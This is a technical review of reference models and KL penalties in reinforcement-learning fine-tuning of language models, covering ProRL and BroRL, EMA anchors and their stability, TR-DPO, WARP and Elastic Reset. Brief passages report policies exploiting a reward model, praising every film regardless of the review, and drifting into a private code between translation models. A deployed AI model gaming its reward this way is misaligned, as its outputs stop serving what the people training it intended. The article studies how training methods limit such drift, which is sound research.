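The extra 1,000 steps brought modest gains. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, between steps 2,000 and 3,000 the average math score rose from 60.14 to 61.69, the code score from 51.43 to 52.00, and the score on Reasoning Gym's logic puzzles from 59.06 to 61.29. Since the team no longer cleared the optimizer, clearing it is evidently not needed for continued improvement. Clearing it may still have helped in Run 2, where the policy had become unstable.

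### The plateau after 3,000 steps

Resets did not sustain the gains indefinitely. In *BroRL*, a follow-up from NVIDIA and two universities, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training the 3,000-step model in two ways. One kept the ProRL recipe, which includes periodic reference resets, and sampled 16 answers per prompt. The other, BroRL (broadened reinforcement learning), sampled 512. The table combines their results with those of a longer BroRL run from NVIDIA's post.

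| Training after step 3,000 | Answers per prompt | Hours | Math | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL, 225 steps | 16 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| ProRL, 535 steps | 16 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| BroRL, 134 steps | 512 | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| BroRL, 191 steps | 512 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
| BroRL, 419 steps | 512 | 394 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

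With the old recipe, math scores stalled and Reasoning Gym scores lost most of their recent gain, while code scores still rose slowly. Nearly all of the drop on Reasoning Gym came from one category of puzzles, "algorithmic", where the score fell from 58.22 to 55.56. Most other categories held steady or improved slightly.

Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the effect of updates on answers the policy doesn't sample. An update makes sampled correct answers more likely and sampled wrong answers less likely. Because probabilities must sum to one, the update also shifts the probabilities of unsampled answers and can make a correct one less likely. They show that, for a single update on a single token, the expected size of this side effect depends on terms of the form p²(1 − p)^N, where p is a token's probability and N is the number of samples. The factor (1 − p)^N is the chance that the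 token is never sampled. For a token with a probability of 1%, that chance is 85% with 16 samples and 0.6% with 512.

They also simulated the process with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. Some correct tokens lost probability during training when there were few samples, but none did when there were very many.

If this explanation is right, a reference reset can't end the plateau, because it doesn't change how many answers the policy samples. Larger groups may also explain much of the improvement in Runs 6 and 7 of the original project that might otherwise be attributed to the two hard resets, since going from 16 to 32 answers raises the chance of sampling an answer with a 1% probability at least once from 15% to 28%.

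The comparison between ProRL and BroRL is also confounded. BroRL used 128 prompts per step instead of 512 but eight times as many answers, and its learning rate was raised by the square root of that factor, about 2.8. It also generated answers almost twice as fast, 72.4 per second against 36.5, because producing many answers to one prompt uses the GPUs more efficiently. In addition, 62% of its samples passed the filter that removes prompts whose answers all get the same score, compared with 41% for ProRL. Part of BroRL's lead at equal training time therefore comes from having more usable data.

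BroRL's lead over ProRL was small at first. After each had trained for about 140 hours, BroRL's success rate across more than 10,000 problems was 0.33 percentage points higher, a highly statistically significant difference (t = 4.84). In math, the lead depended heavily on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. BroRL's score on that contest rose by 7.9 points in 191 steps, while its average over the other five math benchmarks barely changed. The gains in code were broader and continued to step 419, although no ProRL run of the same length exists for comparison.

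### Dropping the KL penalty

A reference reset solves a problem that arises only with a KL penalty, which many teams have removed. NVIDIA borrowed its clipping and prompt filtering from *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that has no KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so there is no point in penalizing the distance. The reward also comes from checking the final answer, which leaves less room for the exploitation that makes a penalty useful in RLHF.

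DAPO, which drops the KL penalty, raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model to 50%, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The team attributed the improvement to five other techniques and did not report the effect of removing the penalty separately, so the result shows that training can succeed without it but not whether removing it helped.

Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) adds a practical reason against using the penalty. Computing it requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory and running it on every answer. The team found the extra memory and computation unjustified because the policy diverged from the reference anyway, and concluded that the penalty mostly hindered training. They also tried using a moving average of the policy as the reference, but found it simpler to adjust the upper clipping limit.

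In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA responds that the argument often applies to base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning. The team started from a distilled model that had already been through that stage, and found that a small penalty helped keep its training stable.

DAPO fits this description, since its team started from a base model, but several other projects don't. Mistral started from instruction-tuned models, and gave the smaller one extra fine-tuning on reasoning before RL. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, another NVIDIA team (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) set β to zero and trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter siblings of the model used in *Scaling Up RL*. Training on math alone improved their AIME 2025 scores by 14.6 and 17.2 points. Chen and colleagues kept entropy from collapsing by making only one update per batch, whereas with two or four updates it collapsed after about 100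 steps.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more direct test, again on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. The team trained a first stage with β = 0.001, then ran a second stage from that checkpoint twice, once with the same penalty and once without. With the penalty, the policy moved back toward the original model and its AIME 2024 score stalled. This supports NVIDIA's claim that an old reference can hold a policy back, even when the penalty's average effect per token looks tiny, though the coefficient here was ten times NVIDIA's. It also contradicts NVIDIA's claim about which models benefit from a penalty. The experiment did not include a run in which the reference moves to the first-stage checkpoint, which would have shown whether a reset works as well as dropping the penalty.

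The most direct challenge to ProRL came from He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model for 4,380 steps with fixed settings, no KL penalty and no resets. It averaged 54.87 on nine math benchmarks, compared with 53.08 for ProRL v2, with about half as many training tokens by their estimate. Rewards rose without long plateaus or sudden drops, and entropy stayed steady. So this model can make stable progress for thousands of steps without a KL penalty or resets.

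The comparison isn't entirely even, because He et al. trained only on math, while ProRL v2 also had to learn programming, science, puzzles and instruction following, where different rewards may pull the policy in different directions. He et al. also did not test resets, which they list among the techniques that might still improve their recipe. But when they added a penalty on very long answers, the plateau on AIME 2024 fell from 55% to 50%, and when they also added a more lenient answer checker, it fell to 45%. Entropy fell by more than half in both cases. ProRL v2 also has a length term, so some of the problems resets were meant to fix may have come from other parts of its recipe.

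### Practice in 2026

Dropping the penalty may harm abilities that math scores don't measure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β = 0 the objective doesn't depend on the original model, so every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, however much else it has forgotten. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text learned faster and scored higher on reasoning without the penalty, but did consistently worse on general benchmarks. The Magistral team saw no such loss, and their larger model scored slightly higher on instruction following and the use of software tools after RL than before. How much a model forgets without the penalty seems to depend on the model and the data, so it is worth testing for.

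Recent projects have not settled on one approach. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a fixed reference with a penalty strength of β = 0.001 as a standard baseline. The penalty left the model's accuracy intact at that strength but lowered it by more than five points at β = 0.1. *KairosVL* (2026), a model for analyzing time series, performed best when trained with the penalty in a first round, which taught it to recognize patterns, and without it in a second round on reasoning.

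A penalty also seems more useful when the reward is less trustworthy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) examines rewards based on the model's own confidence rather than on checking its answers. Such rewards can make a model collapse into very short, repetitive output. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA used, a penalty with β = 0.005 moderately slowed the collapse.

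Reference resets are still used mainly where the training goal moves the policy far from its starting point. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning, but a policy that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason. The method therefore copies the policy into the reference at regular intervals, so that the policy can change a lot, but only gradually. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) gradually moves a model's reasoning from one language into another. It resets the reference and switches on the KL penalty late in training, when the policy has to reason almost entirely in the new language. Removing the reset and the penalty together reduced performance substantially, but the benefit could come from the penalty alone.

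## A reference that follows the policy continuously

A training run can also move the reference a little at a time, by making it an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights. After every update, or every few, the code computes

θref ← η · θref + (1 − η) · θ,

where θ stands for the policy's weights, θref for the reference's weights, and η is a number between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the reference never moves, and at η = 0 it becomes a plain copy of the policy. In between, it is an EMA anchor.

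Zhang and Ba use η = 0.99 and update the anchor every 10 steps. Each update replaces 1% of the anchor, so the influence of any earlier policy halves in about 690 steps. The usual measure of memory is 1/(1 − η) updates, here 100 updates or 1,000 steps, after which that influence has fallen to 37%. If the policy's weights move at a steady pace, the anchor stays about 1,000 steps behind them.

A periodically copied reference is on average half an interval old. To match the average age of Zhang and Ba's reference, a team would have to copy the policy every 2,000 steps, five times the interval in *DeepSeek-R1*. The EMA anchor starts as the initial model, which still makes up 61% of it after 500 steps, so in a short run it behaves much like a fixed reference.

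### Forerunners from 2024

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) updates the reference during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers without sampling new ones. The DPO loss falls as the policy separates each pair more strongly than the reference does. Once this margin is wide, the loss flattens and the pair has little further effect on the policy. Moving the reference toward the policy narrows the margin again. The paper's method, TR-DPO (for "trust region"), moves the reference either with a moving average after every step (a soft update) or by copying the policy at fixed intervals (a hard update).

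Both soft and hard updates helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, was 18.2% with a fixed reference, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. In a smaller model, the team varied β and compared answer quality at equal divergence from the initial model. Fixed and moving references gave similar quality near the initial model. Further away, quality peaked higher and fell later with a moving reference than with a fixed one, which lowering β alone did not achieve.

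*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret et al., 2024) brought the EMA anchor to RLHF. It trains two or more policies separately, each with its own EMA anchor as a moving reference, and merges their weights. It then partially resets the merged policy by moving it back toward the initial model, usually keeping only 30% of the change, and starts the next round from there.

The team tested the anchor separately on a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters. With the initial model as a fixed anchor, the reward stalled at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. With no penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, largely because the policy exploited the reward model. An EMA anchor with β = 0.1 gave the best reward at a given divergence, although the fixed anchor with β = 0.01 matched it at low divergence. Ramé and colleagues explain that the penalty loosens automatically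 because the anchor starts at the initial model and gradually moves away from it.

The anchor accounts for only part of WARP's benefit. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral, a larger open model, the policy trained with just the EMA anchor had a preference score of 0.07, about the same as Google's existing Gemma release. One full round of WARP raised the score to 0.13 and three rounds to 0.18, after which it stopped improving.

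### The lag and the stability condition

An anchor that follows the policy while also pulling on it could make training unstable. Zhang and Ba work out when this happens by tracking the lag δ = θ − θref, the difference between the policy's weights and the anchor's.

For a small lag, the KL divergence is approximately quadratic:

KL(π ‖ πref) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue λ gives the sensitivity in that direction. Moving a distance d along it creates a divergence of about ½λd². The gradient of the approximate KL is Fδ, so one step of plain gradient ascent is

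θ ← θ + α(g − βFδ),

where α is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the reward. Combining this with the anchor's update gives, for each direction separately,

new lag = (η − αβλ) · old lag + αg.

Any existing lag is thus multiplied by η − αβλ at every step. It dies out if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The factor can't reach 1, because η is below 1 and αβλ is not negative, so the only danger is that it falls to −1 or lower. Training is stable if

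αβλmax < 1 + η,

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. The table shows what happens to a lag of 1 at η = 0.99 when the reward gradient is zero.

| αβλ | Factor | Lag over the next three steps | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 | Slow decay |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49, 0.24, 0.12 | Fast decay |
| 1.5 | −0.51 | −0.51, 0.26, −0.13 | Shrinking oscillation |
| 2.1 | −1.11 | −1.11, 1.23, −1.37 | Growing oscillation |

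The policy starts to oscillate when αβλ exceeds η, because the penalty pulls it past the anchor and the next step pulls it back from the other side. When αβλ exceeds 1 + η, each overshoot is larger than the last.

The limit is 1.99 for η = 0.99 and 2 for a fixed reference, so a slow anchor is almost as stable as a fixed one. An anchor that follows the policy very closely is riskier, since the limit falls toward 1 as η approaches 0.

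It is hard to say how close real runs come to the limit. With Zhang and Ba's learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.001, λmax would have to be about two billion to reach it. But the formula assumes plain gradient steps, and they trained with a variant of Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. The formula also assumes that g and F barely change over the period considered. During training, a team could measure the average squared length of the gradient of log π(y|x), which Zhang and Ba give as an upper bound on λmax.

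The same equation shows why an EMA anchor doesn't stop the policy. If the reward gradient stays constant, the lag settles at αg/(1 − η + αβλ), and the penalty cancels a share αβλ/(1 − η + αβλ) of the reward gradient. With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the share is 100%, so the policy stops moving. With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, the penalty cancels only half of the gradient, and the policy and its anchor keep moving together.

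### What the anchor contributed

Zhang and Ba tested their method, EMA-PG, on mathematics and on answering questions with a search engine. EMA-PG combines the EMA anchor with a new estimator of the KL divergence, so working out which part helped takes some care.

The mathematics runs started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model as NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* and used about 40,000 problems. Accuracy on OlympiadBench was 50.8% with ordinary GRPO and 53.9% with EMA-PG. Average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.8%, with gains on every one. Pass@16 also improved, so the higher single-attempt accuracy did not come from reduced variety across attempts. The paper attributes these gains to the anchor in its experimental section but to the two techniques together in its abstract, so the mathematics results don't isolate the anchor's effect.

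In the search experiments, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model to issue search queries while reasoning and tested it on seven datasets. Three contain general questions, and four contain "multi-hop" questions, which require combining several facts. The first two columns of results are averages calculated from the paper's scores.

| Anchor and KL estimator | General | Multi-hop | All seven |
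|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, k3 (GRPO) | 47.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |
| EMA, k3 | 51.2 | 22.5 | 34.8 |
| EMA, Top-k for KL(π ‖ πref) | 52.5 | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| EMA, Top-k for KL(πref ‖ π) | 52.8 | 34.5 | 42.3 |
| EMA, Top-k for KL(π ‖ πref), plus entropy term | 52.9 | 34.7 | 42.5 |

The anchor alone added 3.6 points, about a third of the total gain. It improved both kinds of question by similar amounts. The estimator added most of the rest, almost entirely on multi-hop questions. (The abstract's figure of 35.6% is the relative increase from 31.2 to 42.3. Zhang and Ba's conference abstract has an earlier figure of 33.3%.)

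The Top-k estimator computes the divergence exactly over the k most probable tokens at each position, usually 32, and estimates the remainder from one extra sampled token. Applied to KL(πref ‖ π), it gives the same gradient as k3 on average but with much less noise, which probably explains the jump from 34.8 to 42.3. The second run also used half the learning rate, so the estimator may not account for the whole difference.

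A better estimate of KL(π ‖ πref), the divergence in the usual objective, added only 1.6 points over k3. It caught up when Zhang and Ba added a term that raises entropy by shifting probability from the most likely tokens to the others. KL(πref ‖ π) also kept entropy higher for most of training, so much of the estimator's benefit may come from preserving variety.

The anchor still helped with the better estimator, Top-k, where η = 0.99 did better than a fixed anchor and the other values of η tested. But a gain of 3.6 points from the anchor alone is surprisingly large, because the limit calculated earlier means that the penalty's average push at β = 0.001 is at most 0.002 per token, whatever the anchor. Chance may account for some of the gain, since the table of search results gives no spread across random seeds.

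Zhang and Ba also report that full fine-tuning, in which every weight is trainable, collapsed without a small positive β. This doesn't hold in general, since the JustRL run stayed stable without a penalty. A small penalty with a moving anchor is best seen as a precaution with little downside for a setup that has proved unstable.

### Token-level and sequence-level penalties

In the search experiments, WARP reached 10.6%, compared with 5.9% before training and 31.2% for GRPO. Since WARP also has an EMA anchor, Zhang and Ba attribute its failure to the form of the penalty.

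WARP uses a sequence-level penalty, subtracting β log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] from the reward for the whole answer. GRPO instead uses a token-level penalty, which adds up a separate divergence for each position. Let ρₙ be the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's for token n. On average, the gradient of the sequence-level penalty weights token n in proportion to ρₙ + ρₙ₊₁ + … through the end of the answer, while the gradient of the token-level penalty uses ρₙ alone.

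The sequence-level version is the correct gradient for the objective in the first section. An early token influences everything that follows, so it should receive some of the penalty if it leads to text that is unlikely under the reference. But this version is also noisier. If the log ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum over 1,000 later tokens has a standard deviation of about 3.2, over 30 times that of a single token's log ratio. Zhang and Ba argue that the sequence-level version isn't worth the added noise when answers are long and the reward is reliable.

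The explanation is plausible, but a comparison between WARP and GRPO can't establish it. At the same β, summing over later tokens can also make the penalty much stronger, so the coefficient may have been too high. If the WARP run included the usual step back toward the initial model, that would also have removed much of what the policy had learned about searching. The results of Shah and colleagues count against the explanation, since they found that subtracting k1 from the reward, which is a sequence-level penalty, worked better than using k3 in the loss. A clean test would keep the EMA anchor, tune β separately for each form of penalty and change nothing else.

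### Gradual against periodic updates

Few studies have compared gradual (soft) and periodic (hard) reference updates. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared them in preference training without new samples, across 18 combinations of loss, model size and task. Hard updates every 512 steps beat the fixed-reference method more often than they lost to it in 15 combinations, and soft updates did so in 10. In the Llama 3 experiments, which used hard updates every 32 steps, neither kind was consistently better.

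These results don't show which kind of update is better, because the references also differed greatly in age. The soft updates in the 18 comparisons used η = 0.4, which keeps the reference less than one step behind a steadily moving policy. The copied reference used for hard updates was about 256 steps old on average. Hard updates may have done better only because their reference was older and constrained the policy more.

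*BOND* (2024) provides a comparison closer to RL. It trains a policy on its own samples to imitate the better of two answers drawn from the anchor. The paper tests both copying the policy into the anchor every 50 steps and updating the anchor as an EMA of the policy at every step, and chooses the EMA for J-BOND, the final version. But the anchor also supplies the answers to imitate, so it has a larger role than the reference in GRPO.

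Other recent work compares periodic copying only with a fixed reference. In *ARMOR* (2026), which adds samples from the anchor to RL training, replacing the anchor every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to better final performance than never replacing it. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the benefit depended on the algorithm. The comparison used 8,000 updates and β = 0.01, a penalty ten times as strong as Zhang and Ba's. Moving the reference made no visible difference for GRPO, which averaged 42.6% on five benchmarks with a fixed reference and 42.4% with a copy every 160 updates. The paper's own algorithm, GGPO, averaged 33.0% with the fixed reference and 46.6% with the periodic copy.

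Averaging may have a benefit besides keeping the reference recent. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play small two-player games against themselves, with a penalty toward an EMA of the agent's weights. Agents trained by self-play tend to cycle between strategies, and the average blends the strategies from a whole cycle. In most of the games, the averaged agent was harder to exploit than the latest one. Ramé and colleagues similarly argue that an average of a language model's recent weights can be a better model than the current policy, and so a better reference. Maidment and colleagues compared the EMA penalty with a penalty toward random play, but did not test periodic copies of the agent as the reference.

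There is no direct test in ordinary RL fine-tuning, but the two methods can be partly compared by how they work. Each periodic copy resets the penalty to zero, and it then builds up again, while an EMA anchor keeps it fairly steady. If the policy moves at a constant pace, the quadratic approximation implies that the average divergence from a copied reference is a third higher than from an EMA of the same average age.

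A copied reference and an EMA also respond differently to a sudden bad change in the policy. A copy made just afterward includes the full change. An EMA with Zhang and Ba's settings includes only about 10% of it after 100 steps, which leaves time to notice the problem, but that portion then takes hundreds of steps to fade. A copied reference has the advantage of being an actual checkpoint, which a team can evaluate before adopting it.

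Neither approach needs an extra model in memory beyond the usual reference, but an EMA requires more numerical precision. Suppose a policy weight near 0.02 is 0.001 ahead of its average, and the next update should raise the average by 0.00001. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, neighboring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so the change rounds to zero and the average never moves. The code therefore has to store the average in a more precise format, such as 32-bit, or the reference will unintentionally stay fixed.

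## Elastic Reset: returning the policy to its moving average

Updating the reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, but it doesn't reverse drift that has already happened. Noukhovitch and colleagues designed Elastic Reset to remove that drift while keeping most of the reward the policy has gained.

### The algorithm

Elastic Reset adds resets to an ordinary RL algorithm, which was PPO (proximal policy optimization) in two of the three published experiments. PPO clips probability ratios as GRPO does, but it judges responses using a value function, which is trained to predict how much reward the policy will earn from a given point in a response. If a response earns more reward than predicted, PPO makes it more probable.

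Write θ for the policy's weights, θ̄ for their EMA and θ0 for the initial model. The procedure is as follows.

1. Copy θ0 into both θ and θ̄.
2. Sample responses, score them, and update the policy and the value function as usual.
3. Update the average: θ̄ ← η · θ̄ + (1 − η) · θ.
4. After every n updates, set θ ← θ̄ and then θ̄ ← θ0. Leave the value function as it is.
5. Return to step 2.

The order within step 4 matters because swapping the two assignments would reset the policy to the initial model. If the algorithm has a KL penalty, its reference remains the initial model, so a reset lowers both local and cumulative divergence. Elastic Reset stores one more copy of the weights than ordinary training with a penalty, but that copy never processes text, so it can be stored in cheaper memory.

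A one-dimensional example shows why Elastic Reset also has to return the average to the initial model. Suppose the weights are a single number that starts at 0, and RL raises the policy by 1 at every update. Let η be 0.99, with a reset every 100 updates. At the first reset, the policy is at 100 and the average is at 37, so the policy drops to 37. The table shows the policy through later resets and includes two simpler schemes.

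| Policy's position after a reset | First | Second | Third | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy returns to the initial model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elastic Reset | 37 | 61 | 76 | 102 |
| Policy returns to the average, average carries on | 37 | 74 | 112 | No limit |

If only the policy resets, each cycle begins 37 units further out than the last, so the resets slow the drift but don't stop it. If the average also restarts from 0 each time, it always keeps some weight on the initial model, and the policy's position after a reset levels off at 102. A real policy doesn't move at constant speed, so only the pattern applies to real training, not the specific numbers.

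### Forerunners in deep RL

The idea of resetting a network partway through training came from research on agents that learn games and simulated movement. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed that such agents can overfit to their earliest experience and then fail to learn from later experience. In an extreme test, they updated an agent controlling a four-legged robot 100,000 times on its first 100 data points. The agent still hadn't recovered after collecting almost a million more.

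An agent trained with nine updates per step performed poorly, but a fresh agent that started with the first one's stored experience learned quickly, so the data were not the problem. The remedy was to periodically give some or all of the network's layers new random weights. On a set of 26 Atari games, resetting the last layer of a standard agent every 20,000 steps raised its average score over the middle half of the runs from 0.380 to 0.478. On simulated movement tasks, resets improved the scores of two other agents from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762.

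These agents recovered from a reset within a few thousand steps because they kept learning from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. When Nikishin and colleagues periodically emptied the buffer, performance suffered badly.

Language-model RL usually has no such store. PPO, REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient method) and GRPO are on-policy algorithms, which means they learn from responses the policy has just written. They use each batch for a few updates and then discard it, because old responses no longer reflect what the current policy would write. A policy that returned to its initial weights would have to generate all its training responses again. ITER, an earlier on-policy method by Igl and colleagues, replaces the whole network and trains the new one to imitate the old. Elastic Reset avoids this extra training phase by carrying progress over in the averaged weights and the value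 function.

Resetting to random weights restores an agent's ability to learn, whereas Elastic Reset returns the policy toward a model that already writes well. Random weights would destroy a language model's pretraining. The gains from random resets also grew with the number of updates per step of experience, to more than 100% for one agent at 32 updates per step. PPO fine-tuning makes only a few passes over each batch, so overfitting to early data is probably a smaller problem.

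Nikishin and colleagues found that clearing the optimizer state along with the weights made almost no difference, because the running averages refill quickly. Asadi and colleagues, however, found that clearing the state helped on Atari. A network with new random weights immediately produces large gradients, which may outweigh the old averages. Elastic Reset moves the weights a much shorter distance, so we can't infer much about it from either result.

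### Forerunners in iterated learning

The second source is iterated learning, the study of how languages change as they pass from one generation of learners to the next. Nikishin and colleagues also connect resets to iterated learning. They compare the agent before a reset and the agent after it to two generations, with the replay buffer passing on what the first one learned.

Researchers had already used iterated learning against language drift, which happens when conversational agents train on a task and start to invent their own language. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) starts from a seed model trained on human text, then alternates between optimizing for the task and imitation. The survey *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) describes this as a teacher adapting to the task and a student learning by imitating the teacher. The student picks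 up what is useful for the task, ideally without all of the teacher's quirks.

The main alternative at the time was supervised self-play, which trains on the task and on human text together. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that supervised self-play could collapse late in training and that seeded iterated learning predicted human text less well. They combined the two methods to offset both problems.

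Elastic Reset keeps the cycle of generations but replaces imitation with weight averaging. It doesn't need a generated dataset, a separate imitation phase or human text during RL. But averaging keeps a share of every change, useful or not. It therefore lacks the filtering effect of imitation, where a student that learns from a limited number of examples tends to miss rare oddities.

### The three experiments

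Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the method at three scales. The table gives the main results. Higher is better in every row.

| Experiment | Measure | RL alone | Elastic Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Task: German BLEU | 33.2 | 32.9 |
| Translation | Drift: English BLEU | 29.6 | 36.3 |
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | Task: sentiment score | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| StackLLaMA-7B | Task: gain in reward | 0.81 | 0.96 |
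| StackLLaMA-7B | Drift: HumanEval pass@1 | 7.8% | 11.0% |

In the translation experiment, one model translates French into English and a second translates that English into German. RL rewards the pair for good German but doesn't require good English, so the models can gradually turn the English into a private code. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, can measure both task performance (German) and drift (English). Elastic Reset ended 0.3 points lower in German and 6.7 points higher in English than plain REINFORCE.

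This is the clearest of the three results because the difference is large and English BLEU is not part of the reward. Elastic Reset set a new best result on the benchmark, and the baselines included seeded iterated learning. But a private code can develop far more easily in a two-model relay than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the model that reads the English trains along with the model that writes it.

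The second experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to complete IMDB film reviews with positive sentiment. A classifier supplied the reward. The setup came from a benchmark in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which also reported results that show drift in this task. Without RL, completions scored 0.489 for sentiment, with a perplexity of 32.2. (Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.) When PPO ran with no limit on divergence, the model learned to praise the film whatever the review was about. Sentiment rose to 0.838, but perplexity rose to 41.9 and the number of distinct word pairs fell by about a third.

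Elastic Reset reached a sentiment score of 0.611, compared with 0.596 for PPO with its usual KL penalty, at a similar perplexity. In the original benchmark, PPO's sentiment score varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.023, depending on the batch of runs. With five seeds per method, a gain as small as 0.015 would be only one or two standard errors. The benchmark's own algorithm, NLPO, which bars the policy from using unlikely words, also reached 0.611 in one set of runs and 0.637 in another, again at similar perplexity. The final scores alone are therefore weak evidence for resets on this task.

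The third experiment used StackLLaMA, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that answers technical questions from Stack Exchange. PPO raised the reward-model score by 0.81 and Elastic Reset raised it by 0.96. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, the reward model gives the PPO policy's answers about a 69% chance of being preferred to the initial model's, and the Elastic Reset policy's answers about a 72% chance.

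Noukhovitch and colleagues measured drift with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Elastic Reset left the model's pass@1 at 11.0%, while PPO lowered it to 7.8%. The reward did not directly measure programming ability, so preserving it is more convincing evidence for Elastic Reset than the extra reward is. However, the difference is about five problems, and a single benchmark can't show whether the model kept its other abilities.

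### Reward at equal drift

Final scores can mislead because almost any method can get more reward by drifting further. The unrestrained PPO runs on film reviews would easily have ranked first if sentiment were the only measure. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore plot reward against drift throughout training and compare the methods' rewards at each level of drift.

On such a graph, ordinary PPO moves steadily toward higher reward and higher drift, and a policy reset is a jump back toward the start, with less of both. In the published curves, the policy regained its reward after a reset with less drift than PPO had needed. If it had climbed back along its old curve, the reset would have wasted the training it undid, and stopping PPO earlier would have given the same result. The curves are stronger evidence for Elastic Reset than the final scores because they also allow a comparison with stopping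 PPO early.

Ablations on film reviews compared Elastic Reset with two partial versions. One reset the policy to the initial model, and the other reset it to the moving average but never reset the average. The full method, which resets both the policy and the average, gave the best trade-off between reward and drift. This agrees with the one-dimensional example, where the first variant keeps nothing from training and the second does not limit drift.

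Noukhovitch and colleagues also varied the decay η, the penalty coefficient β and the reset frequency. It is hard to interpret η and the frequency separately because both affect the initial model's share of the average at each reset. If the code updates the average m times between resets, this share is η^m. With η = 0.99, it is 37% after 100 updates and 13% after 200. Halving the reset frequency has the same effect on the share as squaring η. The frequency also determines how much training happens between resets, which η does not affect.

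β acts all the time and on output probabilities, whereas a reset acts at one moment and on weights. A penalty can only oppose drift that shows up as changed probabilities on the training prompts. A reset shrinks every change in the weights, including changes that affect only other kinds of text. That would fit the HumanEval result, since Stack Exchange prompts give the penalty little reason to protect performance on a programming test. The experiments don't establish this, though, and a stronger penalty might have protected HumanEval as well, at some cost in reward.

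### Why the policy might recover quickly

Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest two reasons why a policy can do better after a reset than it did the first time. One is that it now learns with a better value function. Early in an ordinary run, the value function is inaccurate, so it gives the policy a noisy signal and some of the policy's early movement is wasted. After a reset, the policy is back near the start, but the value function has already been trained for thousands of updates. In the film-review benchmark, the two are separate networks, so resetting the policy leaves the value function intact. When they share layers, a reset also changes the features the value function relies on.

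The kept value function is not entirely right for the reset policy either, because it predicts the rewards that the stronger policy was earning. If that policy scored 0.6 on average and the reset policy scores 0.5, the typical response now looks 0.1 worse than expected, and PPO would make even fairly good responses less likely until the predictions adjust. Many implementations subtract the batch average from the advantages, which removes this constant error. The value function is still useful for relative predictions, such as which half-finished reviews are likely to earn higher rewards.

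The other proposed reason is that averaging reduces noise. Each update is partly random because it depends on which prompts and responses happened to be in the batch. If the weights jittered independently around a fixed point, an average with η = 0.99 would reduce the jitter to about 7% of its original size. Successive weights are strongly correlated, so the real reduction is smaller. But noise adds to the distance from the initial model without adding reward, so even a partial reduction would improve the trade-off.

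An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by resetting the policy as before while also giving the value function new weights. If the policy still recovered along a better path, averaging would be the more likely cause.

A third possibility in the film-review runs is that automatic changes to β also sped up recovery. The benchmark adjusts β to keep the policy near a target divergence. When the divergence is more than 20% below the target, each adjustment lowers β by 4%, so 17 adjustments would halve it. If the Elastic Reset runs kept this mechanism, the penalty weakened for a time after every reset. A run that holds β fixed after resets would rule this out.

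### How much the average remembers

It is unclear from the published settings what the resets did, because each one would undo only about 1% of the training since the last. With η between 0.99 and 0.995 and the average updated at every step, the average has a memory of 100 to 200 updates. The resets came more than 20,000 updates apart. By then the initial model's share of the average would be practically zero (0.995²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 10⁻⁴⁴), and the average would trail a steadily moving policy by no more than 200 updates.

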